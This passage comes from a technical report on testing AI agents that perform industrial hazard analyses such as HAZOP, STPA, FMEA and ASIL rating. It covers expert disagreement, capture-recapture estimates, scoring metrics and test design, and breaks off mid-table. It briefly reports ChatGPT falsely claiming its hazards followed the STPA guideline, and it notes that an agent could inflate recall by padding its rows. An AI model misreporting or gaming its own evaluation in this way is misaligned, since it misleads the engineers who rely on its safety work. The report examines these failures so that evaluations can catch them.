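The teams also disagreed about how far the ammonia would spread. Some assumed that in a "catastrophic rupture" the whole refrigerated tank vanished at once, others that the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one that part of the roof broke. Estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate if a ship's tank leaked onto water ranged from 8% to 60%. In unfavourable weather, the distance at which the gas would still kill 1% of people was 65 metres in one analysis and 10 kilometres in two others. A clearer definition would not have removed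 this disagreement, because the experts lacked knowledge of the physics.

Experts also tend to underestimate this spread. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which each team's error range was significantly narrower than the differences between teams. An expert's own error range is therefore a poor guide to how far an agent's figure may reasonably differ from the expert's.

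The teams agreed better on which releases were more likely than on how likely they were. In the first round, all six teams that calculated frequencies placed the truck tank's rupture among the least likely releases. The seventh team counted how many independent failures each release required, which ignores how good each barrier is, and placed the same rupture among the most likely. The teams also used "likely" and "catastrophic" to mean different things.

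The exercise is 25 years old and covers one kind of plant, but a later comparison also found differences between countries. In *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches*, organisations from France, Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium's Walloon Region used very different approaches to assess the same fictitious liquefied-gas plant. A tester who uses one country's analysis as the reference may therefore mark an agent down for following another country's practice.

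### Why hazards go unrecorded

Even teams that agree completely could all have missed something. To check, a researcher needs evidence from outside the studies, such as later accidents.

Taylor (2025), in *Using Accident Anatomy Analysis and Small Language Models*, followed up 105 process plants whose risks he had helped to analyse over 36 years. He led the HAZOP workshops, which included engineers and senior operators, and supplemented them with automated completeness checks and studies of operator error. The plants nevertheless had 82 major accidents, which killed 168 people. The analysts had predicted half of these accidents, but poor safety management allowed them to happen. Taylor attributes the other half to rare types of hazard unknown to the analysts at the time.

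The studies may have found well over half of the hazards, because the hazards they missed are probably overrepresented among the accidents. When a study identifies a hazard, the plant can install a safeguard, and an accident that the safeguard prevents is never counted. Taylor was also judging his own work, and "lack of knowledge" is a kinder explanation than carelessness. Still, about 41 major accidents that nobody predicted are strong evidence that careful expert studies leave serious gaps.

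US accident investigators have found similar gaps. Kaszniak (2010), in *Oversights and omissions in process hazard analyses*, uses US Chemical Safety Board investigations to show that misapplied methods left hazards "undetected or unappreciated". Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, lists reasons why even a competent team can miss hazards. Baybutt worked for a company in the field and wrote partly to defend study teams against blame in court. He argues from experience and gives no counts, so his list doesn't show which reasons are most common.

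Some hazards are outside a study's scope. Baybutt notes that studies made to comply with the US process safety standard must address fires, explosions and toxic releases involving the chemicals that the standard covers, and teams may deliberately leave out everything else. In 2013, an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 12 volunteer firefighters and two members of the public. Fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate was not on the standard's list of highly hazardous chemicals, so a study confined to that list would have had no reason to examine it. CSB's *Investigations with findings related to modernization of process safety management* records that the disaster led to a recommendation to add it.

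Teams miss other hazards because they do not know the mechanism. Sometimes nobody knows it yet, as with the vapour from cascading petrol before Buncefield. More often, perhaps, somebody knows it but is not on the team. Companies staff their teams with people who know the plant, and Baybutt points out that these people seldom have wide experience of unusual phenomena. Taylor suggests checking each study against a large database of past accidents, which can help only if a similar accident has already been recorded.

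A team may also think of a scenario and dismiss it as not credible. According to Baybutt, teams tend to do this when no member has experienced such an event, when the process has run for years without trouble, or when the scenario requires several failures at once. One confident member can persuade the rest to dismiss a scenario. Operators who have often seen a process exceed its temperature limit without harm may come to accept this, although a larger excursion could start a runaway reaction.

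If experts dismiss a scenario and leave it out of their worksheet, it counts as a false positive when an agent later lists it, even if the experts were wrong.

Finally, people overlook hazards they can recognise. HAZOP sessions are long and repetitive, and no team can read every document about a plant. After finding one serious scenario, a team may feel it has dealt with that part of the process and move on. It may copy its findings from one production line to an apparently identical one and not notice that only one of them has a relief valve. Dividing the plant into nodes can also hide an accident whose causes start in different nodes.

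Omissions also occur within rows. AIChE's *PHAs Common Misses Significant Risks* lists studies that stop at "overpressurization" and studies that overlook where a relief device discharges. A tester who only counts matching deviations would not notice that such a row omits a potentially fatal consequence.

An agent does not get bored and can read far more documents than a team can in a meeting, so it could plausibly catch some of the hazards that people overlook. These advantages do not help it find hazards that fall outside the study's scope or arise from a mechanism nobody has recorded. An agent trained on old worksheets may also have learned to leave out whatever earlier teams considered not credible.

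### Estimating what nobody found

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many hazards are missing from every list. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. *Exploring capture recapture methods from historical origins to modern applications* explains that the marked share of the second catch should roughly equal the marked share of the whole population.

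Suppose that Anna finds 40 hazards in a plant and Ben, working separately, finds 30, of which 24 are also on Anna's list. Ben has found 24 of Anna's 40, or 60%. If he found the same share of all hazards, his 30 are 60% of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different hazards out of an estimated 50, so about four remain unseen. Anna's results give the same total, because she found 24 of Ben's 30 hazards, or 80%, and 40 is 80% of 50. If Anna misses 20% of the hazards and Ben independently misses 40%, both miss 8%, which is four out of 50.

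The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose the plant has another 30 hazards, all caused by interactions between its software and its operators, and neither Anna nor Ben has the training to recognise them. Their lists do not change, so the estimate is still 50, but the plant has 80 hazards and 34 of them are unseen. No formula can recover these 30 hazards from the two lists, because the lists contain no evidence of them.

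Analysts with different training may still miss the same hazards if they use the same method. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and other older tools rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete. She favours her own method, STPA, but if she is right about the older tools, two HAZOP teams could miss the same hazards even when working separately.

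The formula can also underestimate the total when analysts share no training or method, because some hazards are harder to find than others. The Chemical Engineer's *How to Assess Hazards* notes that a first assessment finds the easy ones. A plant might have 20 obvious hazards, which both analysts always find, and 50 obscure ones, of which each analyst finds a random fifth. On average, each list has 20 + 10 = 30 hazards, and the lists share 20 + 2 = 22. The estimated total is 30 × 30 ÷ 22, or about 41. The analysts have found 38 between them, so they appear to have missed only three, but they have missed 32. They agree on nearly three quarters of their entries, mostly because both find all the obvious hazards.

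Errors can also make the estimate too high. If the person comparing the lists fails to match eight of Anna and Ben's 24 shared hazards because they are worded differently, the overlap falls to 16 and the estimate rises to 75. Listing hazards that aren't real also raises the estimate, because two analysts are unlikely to invent the same one. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* describes extreme over- and underestimates as a known weakness of the method in software inspection, where reviewers look for defects in the same document.

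The estimate is still useful as a warning. If two careful lists barely overlap and their entries have been matched correctly, the analysts have probably missed many hazards. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that they have missed few, especially if they share a background. The same is true of two agents built on similar language models.

### What a fair comparison with experts requires

When a tester uses a single expert's list as the answer key, an agent can look worse than it is. Measured against Anna's list, Ben's recall is 60% and his precision is 80%. An agent that finds 28 of Anna's 40 hazards has a recall of 70%, which is higher than Ben's. If the agent also finds the six hazards that only Ben noticed, the tester counts all six as false positives.

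A fair test therefore needs at least two independent expert teams, and preferably more, with different backgrounds. The tester should score each team against the others using the same method as for the agent. Each team's list should stay available alongside any agreed list, because merging them hides how much the experts disagreed. For frequencies and ratings, the tester should report the range across teams, because an agent's estimate could differ from one team's by a factor of ten and still be well inside that range.

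The teams and the agent also need the same documents and the same answers to questions about the plant. Otherwise the test partly measures who had better information. Shared definitions matter just as much, as the refrigerated tank in ASSURANCE showed. But if the tester supplies every pipe length and defines every scenario, the test leaves out work that an agent has to do in practice. ASSURANCE avoided this problem by running the exercise first with each team's own inputs and then with common ones. The same design would show whether an agent's errors come from misreading the plant or misjudging it.

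The reference analysis also needs a stated scope. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) argued that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated. If the stated scope shows that the experts never examined start-up or software, a tester can set aside an agent's findings on those subjects instead of counting them as false.

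Some checks do not depend on expert agreement. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification* compares the safeguards listed in 16 HAZOPs with those on the plants' drawings. In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy tested HAZOP and three other methods against real events, collecting 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. A tester could give an agent the design of a plant as it was before an incident and check whether the agent lists what later happened. Such a test can reveal hazards that every expert missed, but it covers only events that have already occurred, and the accident report may be in a language model's training data.

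## Testing whether an agent finds the hazards

The most direct way to test an agent's hazard list is to compare it with one made by experts. Testers can also ask experts to grade the agent's entries, add faults to a design for the agent to find, check the list against past accidents, or run the agent several times on the same plant. None of these tests gives the true share of hazards found, because nobody has a complete list, and each can make an agent look better than it is.

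### Resemblance to an expert worksheet

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same piping and instrumentation diagram and prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model. Each model wrote HAZOP worksheets dozens of pages long without human help, and the researchers compared these with a worksheet prepared by experts.

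All four models wrote text that closely resembled the experts' worksheet, with F1 scores above 86%, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. F1 here measures how similar two texts are by combining precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum).

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose an expert writes, "The outlet valve fails closed and the vessel overpressures", and the agent writes, "The inlet valve fails closed and the vessel overpressures". The rows share eight of their nine words, so precision, recall and F1 based on word overlap are all 89%. But closing the inlet stops the flow into the vessel, so the agent's row describes an accident that would not happen. Measures that compare meanings can have the same weakness, because "inlet" and "outlet" appear in similar contexts.

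The models mostly proposed procedural safeguards. For an overfilling tank, for example, they would more often tell an operator to watch the level than propose an independent cut-off. Gemini wrote the most, with 34.3 scenarios per worksheet and 1.79 safeguards per deviation, but a high count doesn't help if the safeguards are weak or absent from the plant. Llama was the cheapest, at about one cent per worksheet, but checking the worksheets would cost far more. Even at the highest share of valid scenarios, an engineer would have to pick out about 13 sound scenarios from 34. Neither the similarity score nor the share of valid scenarios measures how many of the experts' hazards the models missed.

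These models are from the GPT-4o era, and the best models of December 2026 are far more capable, so their scores of 19% to 37% don't estimate how a current agent would perform. Nobody appears to have published the same test with newer models. Liang and Sin built on this work but had no industrial reference to score against. Schweidtmann used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, for the ammonia plant, but no HAZOP team has judged the model's 72 scenarios. The June 2026 review *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* found that most AI-assisted HAZOP was still at the prototype or pilot stage.

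The closest recent evidence comes from car safety. *SAFARI* (2026) tested nine frontier models on a benchmark built from real industrial hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) documents. The models described hazardous events plausibly but left out parts of the driving situation, which can change how dangerous a malfunction is. Unintended braking, for example, is far more dangerous on a busy motorway than in an empty car park. The benchmark covers only one type of malfunction, so it cannot replace a rerun on plant drawings.

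Text similarity would remain a poor measure of correctness whatever the results of a rerun. It may get worse as models improve, because a model that can imitate the style of a HAZOP worksheet will score well even if it has misread the drawing.

### Matching and weighting hazards

A better comparison counts hazards instead of words, but then somebody has to decide when two rows describe the same hazard. Software often gets this wrong. An early version of the STPA tool by Tetteh and colleagues compared identifiers and reported 100% disagreement between models that used different names for the same controller. The current version compares words. Its match rates are 43 to 61 percentage points lower than those of a method that compares meanings, which the researchers treat as an upper bound.

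Using a language model as the judge may not solve the problem. When Tetteh and colleagues tried one as a cross-check, it agreed only modestly with their text scanner (κ = 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), though this does not show which of the two was wrong. In a safety test, engineers should make the final decision on each match, and accept it only if the cause, the path and the consequence all agree. Under this rule, a row containing only "overfilling" would not match "operator sends petrol to the wrong tank".

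The experts also have to finish their list before they see the agent's. If they make the reference list by correcting the agent's draft, they will probably overlook some of the hazards it omitted, and the agent's recall will look too high. If the reference list comes from a document, recall measures only the share of the document's hazards that the agent found. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, aim for answers that include everything in the source text. This is useful, but an agent can achieve it and still miss every hazard the document omits.

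An agent's accuracy on an early step, such as reading a system diagram, does not measure its recall, the share of hazards it finds. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes a test in which unnamed general-purpose models drafted FMEAs from several automotive system diagrams. Measured against a reference validated with more than 12 years of functional safety experience, the models extracted signals and sorted components into categories with 92% accuracy. Badly drawn diagrams lowered accuracy markedly, and the models could not reliably devise new ways to detect a failure. The 92% measures only how well the models read diagrams. A model could identify every component and still leave out the most important failure. If it misses a component at this stage, all of that component's failure modes will be missing from the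 table.

Once the matches are settled, the tester has to choose a scoring method. Suppose experts have agreed on 20 hazards at a fuel depot. Two could kill several people, six could seriously injure somebody, and twelve would cause a small spill or a stoppage. Agent A writes a short, careful list, and Agent B writes a long, untidy one.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Rows written | 10 | 60 |
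| Real hazards found | 9 | 18 |
| Precision | 90% | 30% |
| Recall | 45% | 90% |
| F1 | 60% | 45% |
| Could kill several people (2) | 0 | 2 |
| Could seriously injure (6) | 3 | 6 |
| Small spill or stoppage (12) | 6 | 10 |
| Recall weighted by consequence | 13% | 99% |

In the last row, each hazard has a weight of 100, 10 or 1, according to its class. The 20 hazards have a total weight of 2 × 100 + 6 × 10 + 12 × 1 = 272. Agent A finds hazards with a total weight of 3 × 10 + 6 × 1 = 36, and Agent B finds hazards with a total weight of 270.

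Agent A has a higher F1 score than Agent B, although it missed both of the hazards that could kill several people. The weights are a judgement, but the weighted ranking does not depend on their exact size. With weights of 10, 3 and 1, Agent A scores 30% and Agent B 96%.

Ordinary recall can also be high when an agent has missed a serious hazard. If Agent B had missed one of the two worst hazards and one minor hazard, instead of two minor ones, its recall would still be 90%, but its weighted recall would drop to 63%. Testers should therefore report recall separately for each class and describe every missed hazard in the worst class.

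Agent B is thorough, but at five minutes per row, an engineer would spend three and a half hours striking out its 42 false rows. An agent could push its weighted recall towards 100% by writing a row for every guideword at every node. The tester can prevent this by setting a limit on the number of rows, or on the reviewers' hours, before the run.

### What expert markers can judge

In blind marking, experts judge each row without knowing who wrote it. The tester puts the agent's rows and those of human analysts into the same layout and shuffles them, so that the experts' opinions of AI don't affect the marks. Unlike text similarity, blind marking measures whether the rows are right. It is much worse at finding omissions, because the experts see only what somebody has written.

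In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) guided a language model through a study of a portable water production system in several steps, with worked examples and instructions to reason before answering. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. An expert can judge the accuracy of a row of the output by reading it, but to judge coverage, the expert has to think of missing hazards just after reading a list that may have steered attention elsewhere. Experts judge coverage more reliably if they write their own lists first.

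The share of rows that an engineer accepts is a form of precision, so it has the same limitation. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) counts accepted items on a case from the *STPA Handbook*. The handbook has been public since 2018, so the worked answer may also be in a model's training data.

Some faults appear only when a marker reads the analysis as a whole. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya et al., 2025) reports a test in which ChatGPT and Gemini were asked to carry out an STPA and a functional resonance analysis (FRAM) on their own. FRAM examines how everyday variations in a system's functions can combine to cause harm. ChatGPT gave fuller answers and kept to the requested format better, but neither model reasoned about the system as a whole or followed up on its own earlier outputs. In an STPA, a model that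 fails to follow up can list a hazard in the first step but no unsafe control action leading to it in the third. Each row may look sensible by itself, so a marker has to follow the links from one step to the next.

Early experiments with ChatGPT are now mainly of historical interest. Jamieson's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes a HAZOP assistant that a British consultancy built in a five-day hackathon around 2023. The team could not eliminate some invented or unsupported findings by changing the prompts, and many users wanted evidence across a range of applications before they would rely on the assistant. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, product safety professionals rated ChatGPT's work on six consumer products and found it better at brainstorming failure modes than at some other tasks.

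*Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a presentation from MIT, shows an error that is still worth testing for. When asked for the hazards of a satellite, ChatGPT listed component failures, such as a processing unit that does not execute commands, whereas STPA hazards are states of the whole satellite. ChatGPT also stated that its hazards followed the STPA guideline, which is a good reason not to accept an agent's assessment of its own work as a test result.

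### Questions with fixed answers

A benchmark with fixed answers avoids disputes between markers. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) has 8,296 multiple-choice questions about ten kinds of industrial equipment, including pumps, compressors and power transformers. The answers come from tables in ISO documents that show which sensors can reveal which failures. A typical question is which of five readings is most relevant to a fault in an electric motor's rotor windings.

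OpenAI's o1, the best of more than 20 models, answered 60.4% of the single-answer questions correctly. Three human experts averaged 60.2% on a subset, so either the questions are hard or the tables differ from what practitioners believe. The researchers then reordered and relabelled the options and had another model reword the questions. The engineering content stayed the same, but o1's accuracy fell to 44.2% and Llama 4 Scout's fell from 54.0% to 24.1%. Newer models may be less affected, but a tester can make the same changes for any model.

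Multiple-choice questions are also easier than a hazard study because they list the right answer. Constantinides and colleagues came closer to real conditions by asking questions with two correct options out of five, without telling the models how many to choose. Every model chose exactly the right pair in fewer than 21% of cases. In a HAZOP, nobody tells the agent how many hazards there are, and it also has to come up with the possible hazards itself.

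Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, found another way a high score can mislead. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 80% of the single-answer questions and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 88%, but a search program with no language model reached 73% by looking for similar training questions. On reworded and reordered questions, the trained model dropped to 41% and the search program to 27%.

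The random split probably explains much of this. Several questions can come from the same entry in a table, so a model that has seen one of them in training has already seen much of what is in the others. A test of a hazard agent should hold out whole plants instead of individual rows, and include a simple search program for comparison.

### Planted faults

A tester can also add a known fault to a design and check whether the agent reports the danger. The tester knows the right answer even if experts disagree about the rest of the plant. For the fuel tank, the tester could redraw the high-level alarm to take its signal from the gauge's sensor. The agent should then point out that the alarm cannot protect against a stuck gauge.

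But an agent might give that warning about every tank. The tester therefore needs a second drawing in which the alarm has its own sensor, and should count a success only if the agent gives the warning for the first drawing but not the second.

Results depend heavily on who chooses the faults. Schweidtmann's automatic checks, for instance, caught every fault written with knowledge of the checks' rules but only a third of the others. The type of fault also matters. *Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures* (2025) tested language models on 34 known errors in chip designs: 19 that appear when software translates the design into a circuit and 15 that appear only when the design runs. The models did well on the first group but had much more room for improvement on the second. According to the paper, 34 errors are too few to cover those that occur in production.

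The planted faults should include combinations of small deviations. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama 3.1 8B on 60 constructed scenarios. When one sensor exceeded its limit, the models scored between 0.975 and 1. When several readings had risen together but each was below its limit, none of the models gave a precautionary warning, and some scores were zero.

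Iqbal tested models on monitoring sensor readings, not on a design study, and all five models are older than the current best. He also decided the correct answers himself. At some plants, engineers may have set the limits low enough that several moderate readings together are harmless, and an agent that stayed silent would be right. Before using such scenarios, a tester should have someone calculate or simulate whether the combination is dangerous.

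### Past accidents

Tests against past accidents, like Suokas and Pyy's, can reveal hazards that every expert missed. *Domain-specific large language model-driven risk analysis of battery energy storage systems* (2026), for example, validates its method against recent battery accidents around the world.

The main difficulty in testing language models on past accidents is that the accidents may be in their training data. An agent that receives the drawings of a British petrol depot and warns of a large vapour cloud may have worked out how petrol breaks into droplets as it falls, or it may have read about the Buncefield explosion. In practical use the difference might not matter, since a good engineer knows about Buncefield too. But if the agent is relying on what it read, the test cannot show how it would do on an accident that nobody has written about.

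Testers can reduce the risk that an agent simply recognises a known accident by using accidents that happened after the model's training ended, with web search switched off. Companies also hold unpublished records of near misses, which may be the best test material. Changing the names and capacities in a famous case helps less, because the agent can still recognise it from the sequence of events. A stronger approach is to change the design so that the accident could no longer happen in the same way, and see whether the agent notices.

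Hindsight affects the marking too. A tester who knows that the high-level switch at Buncefield did not work because its padlock was missing may accept "switch fails" as a prediction of the accident. A row that vague would match many accidents and would not have led anyone to check the padlock. Before seeing the output, the tester should write down how specific a row must be to count. Having the agent analyse similar plants that had no accident also helps, because an agent that writes enough rows will predict almost any accident.

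### Repeated runs

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one run may not be typical. Dokas examined this in *From hallucinations to hazards* (2026), a paper on benchmarking models for hazard analysis. *AI in HAZOP*, a summary by the consultancy SynergenOG, reports that the pilot study ran several safety-critical scenarios three times. It found that the share of successful responses could be stable while the hazard identification scores changed between runs, and that the causal reasoning was poor and unpredictable. The summary gives no figures or model names, so it supports running such tests but does not show how much a current agent's results vary.

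Tetteh and colleagues repeated their STPAs of the brake, the pump and the drone system with different random seeds, the numbers that control a model's random choices. For four models, the number of unsafe control actions was fairly stable, with a standard deviation of at most 12% of the mean in 11 of 12 combinations of model and system. Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced its results exactly.

Repeated runs can produce similar numbers of rows with different content. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini analysed the tool itself, the number of unsafe control actions varied least under the tool's full set of principles, with a standard deviation of 2.4% of the mean across three runs. Yet of the five conditions tested, this one also had the lowest agreement between runs on which safety principles appeared in the analysis (κ = 0.54, against 0.66 to 0.82 in the other four). Three runs are too few to be sure of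 the ranking, but a tester should compare the hazards themselves as well as their number.

Combining several runs recovers some omissions. Suppose a plant has 20 hazards, and the agent finds 10 of them in every run, eight in half of its runs and two never. One run finds 14 on average, or 70%. If the runs vary independently, three of them together find about 17, because all three will miss a given one of the eight uncertain hazards only one time in eight. Further runs bring the total closer to 18, but they also add false rows and never find the last two. Checking how well the runs agree won't reveal those two either, because every run misses them. Capture-recapture fails for the same reason when analysts share a blind spot.

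Fixing the random seed makes an agent's output repeatable and easier to audit, but the agent then misses the same hazards every time. A tester learns more by changing details that should make no difference, such as the order of the documents, the equipment's tag numbers or the wording of the request. If the agent no longer lists a hazard after pump P-101 is renamed P-207, it found that hazard earlier partly by luck.

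### A test for one type of plant

The claim that an agent "finds hazards" is too broad to test. A testable claim about petrol storage depots could be: "Given a depot's current drawings, operating procedures and alarm list, this version of the agent lists at least 95% of the known hazards that could kill somebody, in no more than 300 rows, on every run." The claim is limited to known hazards because no test can count hazards that appear in no source of evidence. The limits of 95% and 300 rows are examples, and the company would have to justify its own.

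The test could proceed as follows:

1. The testers fix the model version, prompts, tools and settings, and write down the pass mark and the rules for matching rows.
2. They draw depots at random from a list that includes old and new sites and different ways of receiving fuel. The developers must never have seen these depots' files, and the files must never have been public.
3. Two expert teams with different backgrounds analyse each depot separately. The testers add hazards from unpublished incidents, and an engineer outside the project plants faults in copies of the drawings.
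4. A third expert team analyses the depots under normal working conditions. The testers also prepare a generic list of petrol tank hazards without looking at any drawing.
5. The agent analyses every depot five times, with harmless changes to tag numbers and document order.
6. Two engineers mark the shuffled rows without knowing who wrote them. If the agent lists a hazard that neither reference team found, somebody checks it at the depot before calling it false.

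Comparing the agent with the generic list shows how much of its score comes from reading the drawings. If the list alone covers 80% of the known hazards and the agent covers 85%, most of the agent's score could have come from general industry knowledge of petrol tanks. The planted faults test its reading more directly, because they exist only in these drawings. The third team represents what the agent would replace or support, so its results are the baseline. Missing 5% of the fatal hazards would be an improvement if the team missed 20%, but not if it missed 2%.

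The testers should report results for each source of evidence separately, because a reassuring average could hide the difference between 95% on the experts' lists and 50% on the unpublished incidents. They should also report the results for the worst run and the worst depot, since a company uses an agent's output one depot at a time and a good average does not protect a site where the agent missed a hazardous connection. The number of depots needed depends on the strength of the claim, but 300 rows from one depot are not 300 independent trials, because one misread drawing can cause errors in dozens of rows.

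A pass would support using the agent to draft hazard lists for depots like those drawn for the test. It would not cover a refrigerated ammonia tank, which has different hazards and different drawings. If the supplier replaces the model, the company has to repeat the test, and it needs different depots if the old answers have reached the developers.

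## Testing whether an agent rates risk and criticality correctly

An agent can list every hazard in a plant and still lead engineers to buy the wrong protection if it rates a fatal hazard as minor. In most rating procedures, somebody judges a few inputs, such as how badly a person could be hurt, and a table or formula then turns those inputs into a level or score. A test that reports only the final result therefore cannot show whether the agent misjudged an input or misapplied the table or formula.

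### How engineers arrive at a rating

In an automotive HARA, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in the driving situation, with E4 meaning more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm at C1, at least 90% at C2, and fewer than 90% at C3.

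ISO 26262 combines the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. QM stands for "quality management" and means that the event needs no ASIL.

| Severity and controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, C1 | QM | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, C2 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S1, C3 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2, C1 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S2, C2 | QM | QM | A | B |
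| S2, C3 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3, C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S3, C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3, C3 | A | B | C | D |

A zero on any scale also gives QM. Otherwise, the table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. An error of one class on any scale can therefore change the result by one level.

Machine builders use a similar procedure from the standard ISO 13849-1 to find the required performance level of a safety function, from a to e. In the standard's risk graph, the level starts at a and rises by two if the injury would be serious, by one if people are frequently exposed, and by one if they could scarcely avoid the harm. For example, if a maintenance worker seldom sets up a machine, and an electric arc could cause a slight burn that the worker could scarcely avoid, the required level is b.

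FMECA, in its original US military form, calculates a criticality number for each way a component can fail:

criticality = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the component's failure rate, α is the share of its failures that take this form, β is the probability that such a failure causes the loss in question, and t is the operating time. Suppose a compressor bearing fails 20 times per million hours, 30% of those failures are seizures, half of the seizures stop production, and the machine runs for 8,000 hours a year. The criticality is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.00002 × 8,000 = 0.024, or one such stoppage in about 42 years, which anyone with enough maintenance records can check.

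Many FMEA sheets instead use the risk priority number (RPN), the product of three scores from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. An RPN does not measure anything, so no maintenance record can confirm it.

### Why multiplied scores can mislead

Suppose one failure would be catastrophic but is rare and fairly easy to detect, giving it a risk priority number (RPN) of 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. Another is moderate, more frequent and a little harder to detect, giving it an RPN of 4 × 5 × 4 = 80. A team that works from the highest RPN to the lowest will deal with the moderate failure first.

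The same reversal appears in a real table in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), which analyses software that plans radiotherapy. Biased outlines for patients from some ethnic groups scored 5 × 7 × 3 = 105. Wrongly set user permissions, which could let the wrong person approve a prescription, ranked lower at 9 × 5 × 2 = 90, even though their severity score was 9 rather than 5.

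The scores only rank failures, so a severity of 10 is not twice as bad as a severity of 5. Multiplying them also magnifies small disagreements. If one assessor scores a failure 4 for severity, occurrence and detection, and another scores it 6 for all three, the RPNs are 64 and 216. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a risk assessment for particle therapy centres, cites a study in which experienced assessors' RPNs varied by a factor of ten. It adds that assessors find it hard to separate occurrence from detection because they disagree about when somebody has caught an error "in time". According to the report, fixed RPN limits are hard to compare between institutions because quite different risks can have the same RPN.

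Car makers' current FMEA handbook replaces the RPN with a table that gives severity the most weight. Where a company still uses RPNs, a tester should compare the agent's three scores with the experts' scores one by one, because an agent that scores severity too low and occurrence too high can still arrive at the experts' RPN. The same can happen with an ASIL. If experts rate an event S3, E4 and C1 and the agent rates it S2, E4 and C2, both ratings give ASIL B.

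### Counting errors in each direction

Accuracy, the share of ratings that match the reference, is misleading when one class is common. Suppose that of 100 hazardous events, 70 are QM, 15 are ASIL A, 10 are B and 5 are C. An agent that always answers "QM" is 70% accurate but misses all 30 events that need protection.

Macro-F1 corrects for this by counting a rare class as much as a common one. The tester calculates F1, which combines precision and recall, separately for each class and takes the plain average. The agent that always answers "QM" has an F1 of 0.82 for QM and zero for the other three classes, so its macro-F1 is only 0.21.

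But macro-F1 does not reflect whether a wrong rating is too low or too high. Suppose a test has 25 events in each of the classes QM, A, B and C. A lenient agent rates five A events as QM, five B events as A and five C events as B. A cautious agent rates five QM events as A, five A events as B and five B events as C. Both agents get the same macro-F1 score.

| | Lenient agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
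| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Events with too little protection | 15 | 0 |
| Events with more protection than they need | 0 | 15 |

The two agents have identical scores, but only the lenient one would put cars on the road with too little protection. A tester should therefore count ratings that are too low separately, and report how many levels too low they are and how many hazardous events the agent dismissed entirely. An average error can hide these mistakes, because a rating two levels too high cancels one that is two levels too low. A single accuracy range, such as the 70–90% that Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy report for their automated FMEA, also doesn't show whether the wrong ratings were too high or too low.

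The test should also discourage ratings that are too high. An agent that answers "ASIL D" every time never under-rates anything, but its ratings are useless and would make every function as expensive as the most critical one. One solution is to penalise under-rating more than over-rating. If an agent gets 10 penalty points for each level too low and 1 for each level too high, the lenient agent gets 150 points and the cautious agent 15. The 10-to-1 ratio is only an example, and the company should set its own before it sees any results.

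When expert teams disagree about an event, the tester should count the agent's rating as too low only if it is below the lowest expert rating.

### Results on real automotive cases

The best evidence about ratings in real engineering files comes from *SAFARI*. Its 3,000 cases come from HARA workshops in several industrial projects. All the cases concern one malfunction, unintended drive force or torque, but they differ in the manoeuvre, road, weather, speeds and other people on the road. Two functional safety engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest. The two engineers were reviewing existing ratings, so engineers who start from scratch would probably agree less often.

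The researchers tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases with two kinds of prompt, which made 18 configurations. Both prompts gave the model the same three similar solved cases. The first added a short instruction on the format of the answer, while the second required the model to write out its reasoning before it answered. Software derived the ASIL from each model's three ratings, so every wrong ASIL came from a wrong rating of severity, exposure or controllability.

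The researchers also wrote a simple set of rules for comparison. Severity is S3 if the scenario includes a pedestrian or cyclist. For other road users, it depends on the difference in speed, with 30 km/h or more giving S3. Exposure is E4 on town roads and motorways and E3 in car parks, and drops by one class in bad weather or poor visibility. Controllability is C2 if there is no driver or the other road user is closer than the safe distance, and otherwise C0.

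| Macro-F1 for | Simple rules | Best model | Configurations that scored below the rules |
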